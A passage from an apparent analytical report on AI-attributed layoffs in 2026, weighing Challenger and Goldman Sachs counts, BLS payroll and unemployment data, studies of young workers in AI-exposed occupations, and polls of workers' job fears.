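| **Total** | **142,393** | **21%** |

The share of cuts attributed to AI tripled in the month after Block's announcement, peaked in May and had almost vanished by October. AI did not get worse over the summer, so its abilities cannot explain these swings. A few large announcements explain some of them, and fashion may explain others.

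The 142,393 cuts equal 0.7 to 0.9 percent of the 16.5 million to 19.8 million job losses that are normal over 11 months. Even in May, the peak month, AI-attributed cuts were at most 2.6 percent of a normal month's losses. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because employers have not yet made some of the announced cuts.

A comparison with 2025 suggests that much of the growth came from a change in how employers label layoffs. Challenger found only 75 job cuts that employers explicitly blamed on AI in the first half of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for June lists 101,743 for the first half of 2026, more than 1,300 times as many. Layoffs actually caused by AI are unlikely to have grown that much in a year.

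But in the first half of 2025 employers also blamed about 20,000 cuts on technology in general, including automation. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that companies were using "technological update" more often. He suspected that some of those cuts were really about AI. If all 20,000 were, the increase was about fivefold, which is still large and much more believable for a year in which AI agents became good enough to write software.

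### Goldman Sachs's count

Goldman Sachs keeps its own tally of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. In a note published on 1 December 2026, its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. According to Lichtenberg, they included a cut only if the company had announced layoffs and named AI as the reason.

Goldman's total is close to Challenger's. CFi.CN reports 214,218 AI-attributed cuts since Challenger began tracking them in 2023. Without the November 2026 cuts, the total is 193,226, about 7 percent below Goldman's. The agreement suggests that neither firm has missed many announcements, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the layoffs, since both firms rely on what companies say.

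Goldman's figure averages about 5,000 layoffs a month over 42 months, but most of them are recent. According to Challenger, employers blamed AI for about 17,000 cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined, nearly 55,000 in 2025, and more than twice that so far in 2026.

Goldman has also estimated AI's effect using a model that doesn't rely on announcements. In June it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, while Challenger's count averaged about 17,000 a month over the first half of the year. Goldman's estimate could be lower because some announced cuts had not yet happened, because employers had blamed AI for cuts with other causes, or because AI had also created jobs in those industries. The estimate makes a large hidden loss in those industries by June unlikely, unless AI was creating jobs there almost as fast.

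### Why the counts may be too high

A company can cut jobs "because of AI" for several reasons. At Salesforce, AI was reportedly already doing part of the work. Managers elsewhere may only hope that it soon will, or may need the savings on salaries to pay for AI. Challenger counts all three together. Andy Challenger acknowledged this in April, saying that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" was going to it. Meta's layoffs, which coincided with heavy spending on data centres, fit that description.

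Peter Cappelli, who teaches management at the Wharton School, thinks this hope is common. He told Lichtenberg that, past the headlines, companies usually say they expect AI to cover the work, which means it hasn't done so yet. He also recalled research from some decades ago on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced because investors rewarded them but never carried out. Share prices stopped rising after these announcements once investors noticed. If some of the companies announcing cuts this year do the same, Challenger will have counted layoffs that never happened.

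Tom's Hardware describes a study that supports Cappelli. It found that companies announcing AI-related layoffs rarely had a mature AI system ready to do the jobs they were cutting, and that their finances were often the real reason. The study still listed customer service, software development and junior technical roles as the jobs under most pressure from AI.

A company that cuts jobs before its tools are ready may have to slow or reverse the cuts. Klarna, a Swedish company that, like Block's Afterpay, lets shoppers pay in instalments, slowed its AI-driven job cuts in 2025 after concluding that they had gone too far. Challenger's total counts announced cuts, so it does not fall if a company later rehires for those jobs.

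#### Oxford Economics on over-hiring

AI-washing goes further than misplaced hope, because the company would have cut the jobs anyway. The best-known accusation comes from Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), published on 7 January, seven weeks before Block's announcement. The firm found that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some were presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was weak demand or past over-hiring.

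Oxford supported this with Challenger's figures. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 cuts, or 4.5 percent of the total, and market and economic conditions for 245,000. NewsNation adds that restructuring accounted for 11 percent and cost-cutting for 7 percent. A month earlier, Goldman's economists had reached a similar view, calling AI's role in current layoffs modest and unproven across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2025, *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs*).

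This part of Oxford's argument is already out of date. AI now accounts for 21 percent of announced cuts, and for several months this year it was the most common reason. By October, market and economic conditions were ahead again, with 130,531 cuts for the year against about 121,400 for AI. That gap is much smaller than in 2025, when market and economic conditions accounted for more than four times as many cuts as AI.

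The shares also provide little evidence about AI-washing. If many employers were exaggerating AI's role, its share would be too large. A low share shows only that such exaggeration was not yet common.

Oxford's other test was productivity. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, the remaining workers should be producing much more, and in general they weren't. This is good evidence against mass replacement, but it can't show whether 55,000 layoffs were honestly described. Even if AI had fully taken over the work of 55,000 people, output per worker would have risen by only about 0.03 percent. For this year's 142,393 layoffs, the rise would be about 0.09 percent. Changes that small can't be distinguished from normal revisions to the data.

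It is still reasonable to suspect the motives of chief executives who blame AI for layoffs, because doing so makes them look innovative and spares them from explaining weak sales or careless hiring. Over-hiring was also widespread in technology, the industry with the most layoffs. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for December 2025, Andy Challenger attributed the industry's job losses to its rapid move into AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade". Dorsey has admitted that Block over-hired.

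The suspicion is hard to quantify because an outsider would need to know what the company would have done without AI. Even a firm that hired too many people in 2021 and bought good coding tools in 2026 may not know which of the two made a job unnecessary. Oxford's researchers did not estimate what share of AI-attributed layoffs had other causes, so we can't tell from their report whether to discount the total by a tenth or by most of it.

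#### What executives say in surveys

Surveys suggest that more employers expected to cut jobs because of AI than had done so. In January 2025, the World Economic Forum reported that four in ten employers expected to reduce staff where AI could automate tasks. Nine months later, Goldman's bankers found that 11 percent of their clients were cutting jobs because of AI. The surveys covered different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Cappelli's view that companies were talking mostly about the future.

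Expectations may matter more now than they did then. Andy Challenger said that in November's announcements, consumer goods makers and insurers were tying AI to long-term plans for how people work. The insurer Allstate, for example, was planning to cut staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. A company planning several years ahead has less reason to pretend that the technology is ready today.

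### Why the counts may be too low

Both counts start with an announcement, so they miss jobs that disappear because an employer quietly stops hiring. Suppose a bank has 100 people checking documents and 10 of them leave each year. If AI speeds up the work and the bank replaces nobody, the team will be down to 50 people after five years. Neither Goldman nor Challenger would count those 50 lost jobs, because the bank laid nobody off.

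The people who lose out in this example are the applicants the bank would have hired, who are often young and at the start of their careers. The bank never advertised the jobs, so these people cannot know that they missed out because of AI.

Companies may also cut jobs because of AI without saying so. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive in 2025 that some avoided mentioning AI because they didn't want the press attention. Most of the incentives Oxford describes apply to companies with investors to impress. A hospital or local newspaper that replaced staff with AI might expect only anger from patients or readers, so it would have good reason to call the cut a restructuring.

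The lists also tend to miss contractors and freelancers. A company that ends its contract with an outside call centre or a freelance illustrator usually has no layoff to announce. The call centre may later cut staff and give the lost contract as the reason. In the first half of 2026, Challenger counted 38,755 job cuts attributed to lost contracts, but its figures don't show how many of the customers who ended those contracts had switched to AI.

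#### Official layoff notices

Government records avoid the problem of plans that stretch to 2030, because they cover layoffs that companies have actually scheduled. Under a federal law known as WARN, larger companies must usually file notice 60 days before a mass layoff or site closure, and some states have stricter versions.

But the lists do little to show whether AI played a part in the layoffs, because the federal law doesn't require employers to say. It also exempts small companies and many smaller layoffs. In *List of companies laying off employees in December*, Blake (2026) found notices covering a little over 4,000 workers for that month. More than half worked for the ice-cream maker Dreyer's, and another 875 worked for the cable company Comcast.

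The difference between those 4,000 or so workers and the 75,321 cuts announced in November is due partly to coverage and partly to timing. Many announced cuts will take effect months or years later, and companies will make some of them by not replacing people who leave. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026), new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the latest week reported in early December, the lowest since 1969, just as Challenger reported a 71 percent jump in announcements. People with generous severance pay may wait before they claim, but widespread layoffs that had already happened would normally raise claims.

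### How far off could the total be?

Nobody has measured either error well enough to correct the total. As a rough guide to the range, if half of this year's AI-attributed cuts would have happened anyway, AI caused about 71,000 of them. The study that Tom's Hardware describes would support a lower number, at least for jobs that AI had already taken over when the layoffs happened.

Layoff counts can also understate the jobs lost to AI, because they leave out vacancies that employers decide not to fill. Meta and Snap both said how many vacancies they would leave unfilled. Together they announced about 9,000 layoffs and 6,300 unfilled vacancies, or seven vacancies for every ten layoffs. If every employer that blamed AI left vacancies unfilled at the same rate, and all of their layoffs were due to AI, the total for 2026 would be about 242,000 jobs. That total excludes companies that never announced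 anything, whose cuts are the hardest to estimate.

Even 242,000 extra unemployed people would raise the national unemployment rate by only about a seventh of a percentage point. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that the data showed no sign of AI replacing workers on a large scale. But 242,000 job losses could be serious for customer service agents or junior programmers if they fell mostly on those groups. Employment figures for those occupations would reflect reduced hiring as well as layoffs.

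## Do the national figures show white-collar job loss?

The official figures show no mass loss of white-collar jobs by November 2026. Unemployment fell from 4.4 percent in February, when Block announced its layoffs, to 4.0 percent in November. InvestorPlace had expected AI to raise unemployment from 4.2 percent to between 8 and 13 percent. Insurers, telecoms companies and software publishers have fewer employees than a year ago, but law firms, consultancies and engineering firms have more.

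It is harder to rule out harm to young people looking for their first office job. Several studies find that employment or hiring has fallen among young workers in the occupations where AI is most useful, though researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Such losses could seriously hurt a graduating class but raise the national unemployment rate by only a tenth or two of a percentage point.

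### Unemployment and payrolls month by month

The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs two monthly surveys. One covers about 60,000 households and records who is working and who is looking for work, which gives the unemployment rate. The other covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and counts the people on their payrolls. The two surveys can show different trends, as in November, when unemployment fell although employers had slightly fewer staff.

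The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures up to October. The later revisions to September and October payrolls come from Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), and the November figures come from Rainey.

| Month in 2026 | Change in payrolls | Labour force | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | +160,000 | 170.5 million | 4.3% |
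| February | −156,000 | 170.5 million | 4.4% |
| March | +214,000 | 170.1 million | 4.3% |
| April | +148,000 | 170.0 million | 4.3% |
| May | +63,000 | 170.1 million | 4.3% |
| June | +31,000 | 169.4 million | 4.2% |
| July | −10,000 | 169.1 million | 4.1% |
| August | +186,000 | 169.8 million | 4.1% |
| September | +3,000 | 170.3 million | 4.2% |
| October | +144,000 | 170.7 million | 4.1% |
| November | −6,000 | 170.5 million | 4.0% |

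Payrolls grew by 777,000 over the eleven months, or about 71,000 a month. That is much higher than the 2025 average of 9,700 a month, but less than half the pace of 2023 and 2024. The worst month was February, when payrolls fell partly because of a strike in health care, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. But the margin of error on a monthly payroll change is about 122,000 either way, so the loss is indistinguishable from a modest gain. The payroll company ADP separately estimated that the private sector gained 76,000 jobs that month.

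Most of the November job losses were also outside offices. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics described hiring as flat in every major industry.

### Has a shrinking labour force hidden the losses?

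Unemployment fell in November partly because people stopped looking for work, which shrank the labour force by 178,000. If those 178,000 people had all kept looking without success, the unemployment rate would have stayed at about 4.1 percent.

Rainey also reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. Nearly all of that drop came between December 2025 and January 2026. The Bureau updates its population estimates every January, so much of the drop may come from the new estimates rather than from people leaving the labour force. From January to November 2026 the labour force hardly changed.

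Even if the whole million were real and every one of them wanted a job, counting them as unemployed would raise November's rate to 4.6 percent. That is about the same as the 4.5 percent a year earlier and well below the 8 percent at the bottom of InvestorPlace's range.

Other official measures count some people who have given up looking for work. The number who want a job but are not looking was 6.0 million in both June and October. A broader unemployment rate, which adds people who recently stopped looking and people who can find only part-time work, fell to 7.5 percent in November, its lowest since January 2025. Neither measure counts a laid-off 60-year-old manager who retires and says in the survey that they no longer want a job.

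Slow growth in the labour force has also held unemployment down. Baby boomers are retiring, and the Trump administration's immigration policies have reduced the number of new workers. Inquisitr reports that some economists therefore think the economy now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. If more people had been entering the labour force, 71,000 new jobs a month might not have been enough to stop unemployment from rising. The low rate is good evidence against mass joblessness, but it doesn't mean employers are eager to hire.

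This is why economists read the November report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because most people who want work already have it. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it shockingly weak and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation.

### Jobs in the office industries

The three industries closest to what InvestorPlace calls the knowledge economy had about 34.4 million jobs in February and about the same number in October. InvestorPlace's central case would require a loss of roughly 11 million jobs.

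That steady total combines two declines and one increase. In the year to October, the information sector lost 119,000 jobs, or 4.2 percent, and financial activities lost 99,000, or 1.1 percent. Professional and business services gained 269,000, or 1.2 percent. The changes in the year to September were similar, and all were larger than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' margins of error, so they are unlikely to be due to sampling error.

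About half of the increase in professional and business services came from administrative, support and waste services. A narrower definition of the knowledge economy includes only information, finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical firms. Employment in those industries fell by about 89,000, or 0.4 percent, while total private employment grew 0.7 percent.

The table shows where the losses are. It compares October 2025 with preliminary figures for October 2026 and includes the industries most relevant to the forecasts.

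| Industry | Change in jobs | Percentage change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecommunications | −35,000 | −5.9% |
| Film and sound recording | −19,600 | −5.6% |
| Data processing and web hosting | −25,900 | −5.4% |
| Business support, including call centres | −21,300 | −3.3% |
| Insurance | −89,700 | −3.0% |
| Publishing, including software | −23,500 | −2.6% |
| Commercial banking | −26,100 | −1.9% |
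| Computer systems design | −25,600 | −1.1% |
| Advertising and public relations | −2,900 | −0.6% |
| Accounting and payroll services | −500 | 0.0% |
| Legal services | +22,800 | +1.9% |
| Management and technical consulting | +45,700 | +2.5% |
| Securities and investment funds | +29,100 | +2.5% |
| Architecture and engineering | +50,200 | +2.9% |
| All private employers | +943,000 | +0.7% |

Some of these losses fit what people feared from AI. Call centres and insurers do a lot of routine work with text and forms. The three industries closest to programming (software publishing, data processing and computer systems design) together lost 75,000 jobs, about 2 percent. But film studios and telecoms companies, which have had other problems, lost a larger share of their jobs than any of these industries.

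Suleyman's forecast covered lawyers, accountants and marketing staff. Since last autumn, law firms have added staff, accounting firms have stayed the same size, and advertising firms have shrunk a little. These figures aren't enough to establish how AI is affecting the three occupations, because many lawyers and accountants work for banks or manufacturers, and law firms also employ people such as receptionists. Still, if demand for legal work were collapsing rapidly, law firms should have shrunk by now.

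The timing of job losses in the information industry suggests that Block did not start them. The industry lost 35,000 jobs between January and December 2025, and the decline then became much faster, with 108,000 jobs lost in the ten months to October 2026. But 50,000 of those jobs had gone by February, before most of Block's staff left. The industry lost another 19,000 jobs in June. In August it lost 23,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026). Data processing and web hosting firms accounted for 8,000 of the August losses, even though companies were spending heavily on data centres.

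That spending has created jobs elsewhere. Specialist contractors on non-residential buildings, such as electricians and plumbers, employed 101,000 more people in October than a year earlier, while those working on homes employed 36,000 fewer. Makers of electrical equipment added nearly 19,000 jobs. The Associated Press linked November's gain in construction jobs to the AI boom, Inquisitr reports. National payrolls could therefore look healthy while AI destroyed some office jobs and its data centres created others for electricians. So far, the losses in office industries are small enough to go unnoticed in the total.

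### Graduates and the pace of hiring

Unemployment among college graduates did not rise between June and October, though it should have if AI were putting large numbers of established professionals out of work. The rate for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.7 percent in June and 2.6 percent in October. The October rate for people who had finished high school but not gone to college was 3.8 percent.

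The rates by industry are also far below InvestorPlace's prediction of 15 to 23 percent unemployment in the knowledge economy. In October, before seasonal adjustment, unemployment was 2.3 percent among people from finance and 3.4 percent among those from professional and business services. The highest rate was 6.4 percent in information, slightly above the rate in hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses. That is a bad job market for people in media, telecoms and software publishing, but they account for only 171,000 of the country's 7 million or so unemployed people.

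The unemployment rates by occupation and industry leave out people who have never had a job, because the Bureau classifies unemployed people by their last job. Its October figures by occupation omit about 780,000 unemployed people, almost exactly the number looking for their first job. The unemployment rate for management and professional occupations was 2.1 percent that month. Including the first-time job seekers would have raised it to 3.1 percent if all of them had been seeking such work.

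The figures for graduates have a similar problem, because they start at age 25 and most people finish a first degree before then. For people aged 20 to 24, with or without degrees, unemployment was 7.1 percent from June to August, 8.0 percent in September and 7.5 percent in October. These rates are high, but young workers usually have higher unemployment than older ones, and monthly figures for a small group vary too much to establish a trend.

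The number of unemployed people looking for a first job gives little sign of a sudden shock either. It was 772,000 in June and 778,000 in October. But this figure excludes graduates who work in cafés while they apply for office jobs or who return to university.

There is better evidence that people who are out of work struggle to find another job. In November, the average unemployed person had been looking for 27.4 weeks, the longest average since December 2021. A minority with very long searches pulls this average up, and in October half of the unemployed had been looking for less than 12 weeks. In the latest monthly count, layoffs fell to 1.5 million and job openings rose to 7.7 million. Employers seem to be keeping their staff and advertising jobs, but filling them slowly.

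AI is one possible reason for slow hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* gives more ordinary reasons, high interest rates and inflation. The Federal Reserve raised rates in September, and investors expect another increase on 9 December. Those pressures affect builders and restaurants as well as banks, so national hiring figures cannot separate their effects from AI's. Researchers have tried to separate them by comparing different kinds of jobs.

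### Studies of jobs exposed to AI

Most of this research divides occupations by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. If AI is reducing employment, more exposed occupations should have done worse than others since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The best-known result comes from a 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), they found that after generative AI came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Employment was more stable for older workers in the same occupations and for workers in less exposed ones.

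A relative decline of 13 percent measures the change in those young workers' employment against the change in another group's, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment starts at 100 in both groups, then falls to 94 in the exposed group and rises to 108 in the other, the exposed group has declined by 13 percent relative to the other but has lost only 6 percent of its jobs. Employers may also have laid nobody off, because employment in this age group falls whenever they hire fewer graduates than the number of their workers who turn 26.

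Studies from 2026 have found similar patterns. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites newer work by Brynjolfsson's group and two other teams, who report falling employment or hiring among young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Sweden. A study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that firms in Britain with high exposure to AI have slowed their hiring, especially for junior jobs. Ando and colleagues found that online job advertisements in 110 economies have declined in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT appeared.

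AI would plausibly affect beginners first. Junior staff in banks, law firms and software companies often draft, summarise and write simple code, which AI does well, while their seniors deal with clients and make decisions. But in another study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant made customer-support agents more productive, and the newest and least skilled gained the most. A firm could respond by hiring more juniors, since each is now worth more, or by getting the same work from fewer.

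#### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic boom

The main difficulty with these studies is separating the effects of AI from those of other economic changes. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, eight months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, had just finished the hiring spree that Block and others later regretted. The end of that hiring would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

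*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that occupations exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release. If so, something else must have started the decline, though AI could have prolonged it.

Employment of older workers in the same occupations has held steady, which is some evidence that interest rates aren't the whole explanation, since expensive loans give a company reason to cut jobs at every age. But companies that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and that also hurts young workers most. The comparison by age therefore narrows the possible explanations, but AI isn't the only one left.

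Remote work is another possible explanation. Jobs done on a computer tend to be exposed to AI and are also the easiest to do from home. If managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, they may prefer experienced staff for reasons unrelated to AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the apparent effect of AI became considerably weaker in some settings once they accounted for remote work.

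#### Studies that find no effect

By contrast, Fairlie and Wu and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in 2026 no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment after the new language models appeared. National studies from Denmark and the United States, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. SIEPR's finding that unemployment had risen slightly less among the most exposed workers is consistent with these results.

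These results don't rule out harm to beginners. A study of overall employment averages a few million young people with many more older colleagues whose jobs are safe. A study of unemployment by occupation may leave out graduates who have never had a job, because surveys like the Bureau's don't assign them an occupation.

Freelancers can also be missing from the usual figures because they are on nobody's payroll. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Demand for freelance writing and translation later dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent. The link to AI is more convincing here than in the payroll studies because the decline began soon after the release and clients can switch from a freelancer to a chatbot within a day.

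#### Which jobs count as exposed?

Researchers also disagree about which occupations to count as exposed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven ways of predicting exposure and finds that they differ markedly. The recent ones agree that physical work has low exposure, but data on how people use Anthropic's models suggest high exposure for social jobs such as teaching and advising. Schools employ millions of people and have not replaced them with chatbots, so a study that counts teachers as exposed will tend to find a smaller effect than one that doesn't.

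*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) measures exposure by where AI could plausibly halve the time a task takes without lowering quality, and warns that this is not a prediction of job loss. High exposure can be good for workers, because customers may buy more of a service if faster work makes it cheaper.

Based on these studies, hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has probably weakened, but it is unclear how much of that is due to AI. The 13 percent figure dates from 2025, before companies had the coding agents that impressed Dorsey. If those agents have changed what employers want from junior workers, the effect could now be larger.

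### Why losses among the young barely show

About 15.9 million Americans aged 20 to 24 are working or looking for work. If 3 million of them are in, or trying to enter, the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI eliminates 13 percent of their jobs, that would affect 390,000 people.

If all of them were unemployed, the rate for their age group would rise by about 2.5 percentage points, from 7.5 percent to nearly 10. The national rate would rise by only 0.23 points, because the labour force has 170 million people. If half of them found other work or returned to university, the national increase would be 0.11 points. November's fall in the number of people looking for work lowered the national rate by about that much.

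Such a small change would also be hard to detect. When unemployment is around 6 percent, the Bureau's margin of error for a monthly change in the rate is about 0.3 percentage points. The rate should still drift upwards over several years, but changes in interest rates, immigration and retirement could easily hide a rise of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

The national unemployment rate would rise more if the harm lasted. If 200,000 people in every graduating class never found work, there would be 2 million of them after ten years, enough to add about 1.2 percentage points to the rate. But most people eventually find a job, so lasting harm would be more likely to show up in their pay and the kind of work they do. Average wages rose 3.0 percent in the year to November, while prices rose 3.7 percent. The wage figure covers all workers, though, and high inflation is enough to explain the fall in real wages.

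### What has happened to the forecasts?

The national figures contradict claims, such as Milk Road's, that AI was already causing mass unemployment in early 2026. Within days of Block's announcement, Morrow argued in *Don't freak out* that this was not happening yet, but conceded that unemployment was about half a percentage point higher than in late 2023. That gap has since roughly halved.

The investment firm Unicus predicted high unemployment and stubborn inflation into the second half of 2026. It was wrong about unemployment, which stayed between 4.0 and 4.2 percent from July to November, but right about inflation, which was well above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target.

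InvestorPlace called its forecast imminent, but unemployment has fallen for nine months. The article gave no date, so unemployment could still rise to the level it predicted. Today's low rate does little to rule that out. Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in April 2008 to 9.0 percent a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though that was during a financial crisis. A similar rise would support InvestorPlace's argument only if it came from office workers losing their jobs to AI and lasted after the economy recovered.

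Yang predicted that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs by August 2027 at the latest, and that deadline has not yet passed. In October 2026, 1.6 million unemployed people had last worked in management or professional jobs. Another 2 million would more than double that number, which has shown no sign of rising so far.

The recession in Citrini's scenario is not due until 2027 either, but the job market is not following the scenario. The latest count of job openings is 40 percent above the scenario's figure for October. There is also little sign of the shortfall in demand that the spiral depends on. With prices rising by almost 4 percent a year, the Federal Reserve is raising interest rates to restrain spending.

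Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, not jobs, so employment figures are a poor test of it. Amodei's warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs is closer to what the studies of young workers measure. Their results point in the direction he feared, but a relative decline of 13 percent in the most exposed occupations is far less than half. The Bureau publishes no count of entry-level office jobs that would show how much further the decline has gone since 2025.

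## How worried were workers, and how did lawmakers respond?

Americans became more afraid of losing their jobs to AI in 2026, but the fear was already rising before Block's layoffs and the Citrini scenario. About a quarter of workers now worry about their own jobs, while more than 70 percent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs. There is little sign that workers have responded by saving more or joining unions.

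Congress has done little so far. The most direct proposal on AI layoffs would require large employers to report them but would not tax or delay them. It had apparently not become law by August 2026.

### Polls before and after February

Every August, Gallup asks people with jobs whether they worry that theirs will "become obsolete because of technology" in the near future. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the latest result. In a much larger survey in February, Gallup asked 23,717 employees how likely it was that new technology would eliminate their job within five years (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Fortune (2026) compares the results with 2025. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) draws on a rotating panel of about 1,300 heads of household. Those with jobs answered questions about losing their job to AI in December 2024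 and December 2025.

Two other polls were about jobs nationwide. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* covers the next ten years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults about the next twenty years.

| Belief | Earlier poll | Later poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried that own job will become obsolete | 20% (August 2025) | 27% (August 2026) |
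| Own job likely to disappear within five years | 15% (2025) | 18% (February 2026) |
| Concerned about losing own job to AI | 5% (December 2024) | 10% (December 2025) |
| AI will reduce US jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| AI will reduce US jobs over twenty years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |

Workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI was growing before Block announced its layoffs. It had doubled in the Boston Fed's survey by December 2025. Gallup finished its large survey on 19 February, three days before Citrini posted its scenario and a week before Block's announcement, though some of the employees it surveyed may have read Shumer's essay.

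Gallup's August poll is more consistent with Block's layoffs having increased worry. The share of workers who were worried was 22 percent in 2023, according to Gallup (2023), and 20 percent in 2025, then rose seven points in the year that included the layoffs. But much better coding agents, Amazon's 30,000 job cuts and a surge in layoffs that employers blamed on AI could also have contributed that year. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because Gallup (2026) interviewed only 507 people with jobs, and two samples that small can occasionally differ by seven points by chance.

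To isolate Block's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before and just after 26 February. The New York Fed surveys households every month, though it asks about losing a job for any reason. Its *Labor Market Expectations Soften Slightly, but Delinquency Expectations Improve* (2026) reports that people felt slightly safer in their jobs in February, but most of that month had passed before Block's announcement. Its *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026) reports that by August, expectations of higher unemployment were at their highest since April 2020. August is too long after the announcement to attribute the change to Block, and actual unemployment was only 4.1 percent.

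In August 2025, 71 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently", as Davis (2025) reported in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*. In June 2026, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) reported that 53 percent were concerned that AI could cost someone in their own household a job. Because the two polls asked different questions, the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell.

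Even polls that ask similar questions get different results. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities. An Economist/YouGov poll from around the same time, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, found that 63 percent expected fewer jobs. This seven-point gap is as large as any increase in the table.

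### Their own jobs and other people's

People worry far more about jobs in general than about their own. In the Boston Fed's December 2025 survey, 10 percent feared for their own job, while 60 percent expected AI layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. Both could be right, because if AI eliminated a tenth of an industry's jobs, everyone who expected cuts would be correct and nine in ten workers would still keep their jobs.

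The New York Fed's August survey shows a similar split. People had become more pessimistic about national unemployment but slightly less worried about losing their own job than in July. News of layoffs at famous companies could have this effect, because people learn something about the economy from it but little about their own employer.

Young adults' views have changed the most. In Pew's survey, the share of people under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, while among people aged 65 and over it rose from 58 to 63 percent. This fits the evidence that hiring has weakened for young people in jobs exposed to AI, but news coverage can also make people worried.

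### White-collar and other workers

In 2021, Gallup found that only 8 percent of employed graduates feared that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with about 24 percent of workers without a degree. By August 2023, the share had risen to 20 percent among graduates and barely changed among other workers. ChatGPT came out between those two polls. Most of the gap had closed more than two years before Block's layoffs. In 2026, worry rose in both groups, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report.

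The Boston Fed found the most striking change among people with advanced degrees. In December 2024, no respondents with a doctorate or professional degree feared losing their job to AI. A year later, 14 percent of those with doctorates and more than 11 percent of those with professional degrees did. But few people in a panel of 1,300 have a doctorate, so the 14 percent may be only a handful of workers.

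White-collar workers also use AI more. About half of them use it at least a few times a month, compared with a quarter or fewer of blue-collar workers, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026). Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis found from Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026 that people who used AI several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their job within five years. Frequent users may worry more because they have seen what the tools can do, or because they work in occupations where AI can do more of the work. Makridis found that workers in such occupations were more worried than others, and that the gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026.

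Workers' fear of losing their jobs also varied with whether they thought AI had made them more productive. In the Boston Fed's analysis, those who strongly agreed that it had and those who strongly disagreed were the least worried, while those with neutral views were the most worried. The researchers suggest that the neutral group was using AI for some of their work without much benefit, and so had reason to worry.

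### What worried workers did

The Boston Fed found that the share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings rose from 11 percent in December 2024 to 21 percent in December 2025. Workers worried about AI were especially likely to expect this, whereas frightened workers in the Citrini scenario save more.

Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may not keep spending. Among people who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, those with this fear were twice as likely as the others to expect to save less. They may have expected lower incomes or higher prices. People who lose their jobs with little saved have to cut their spending sooner.

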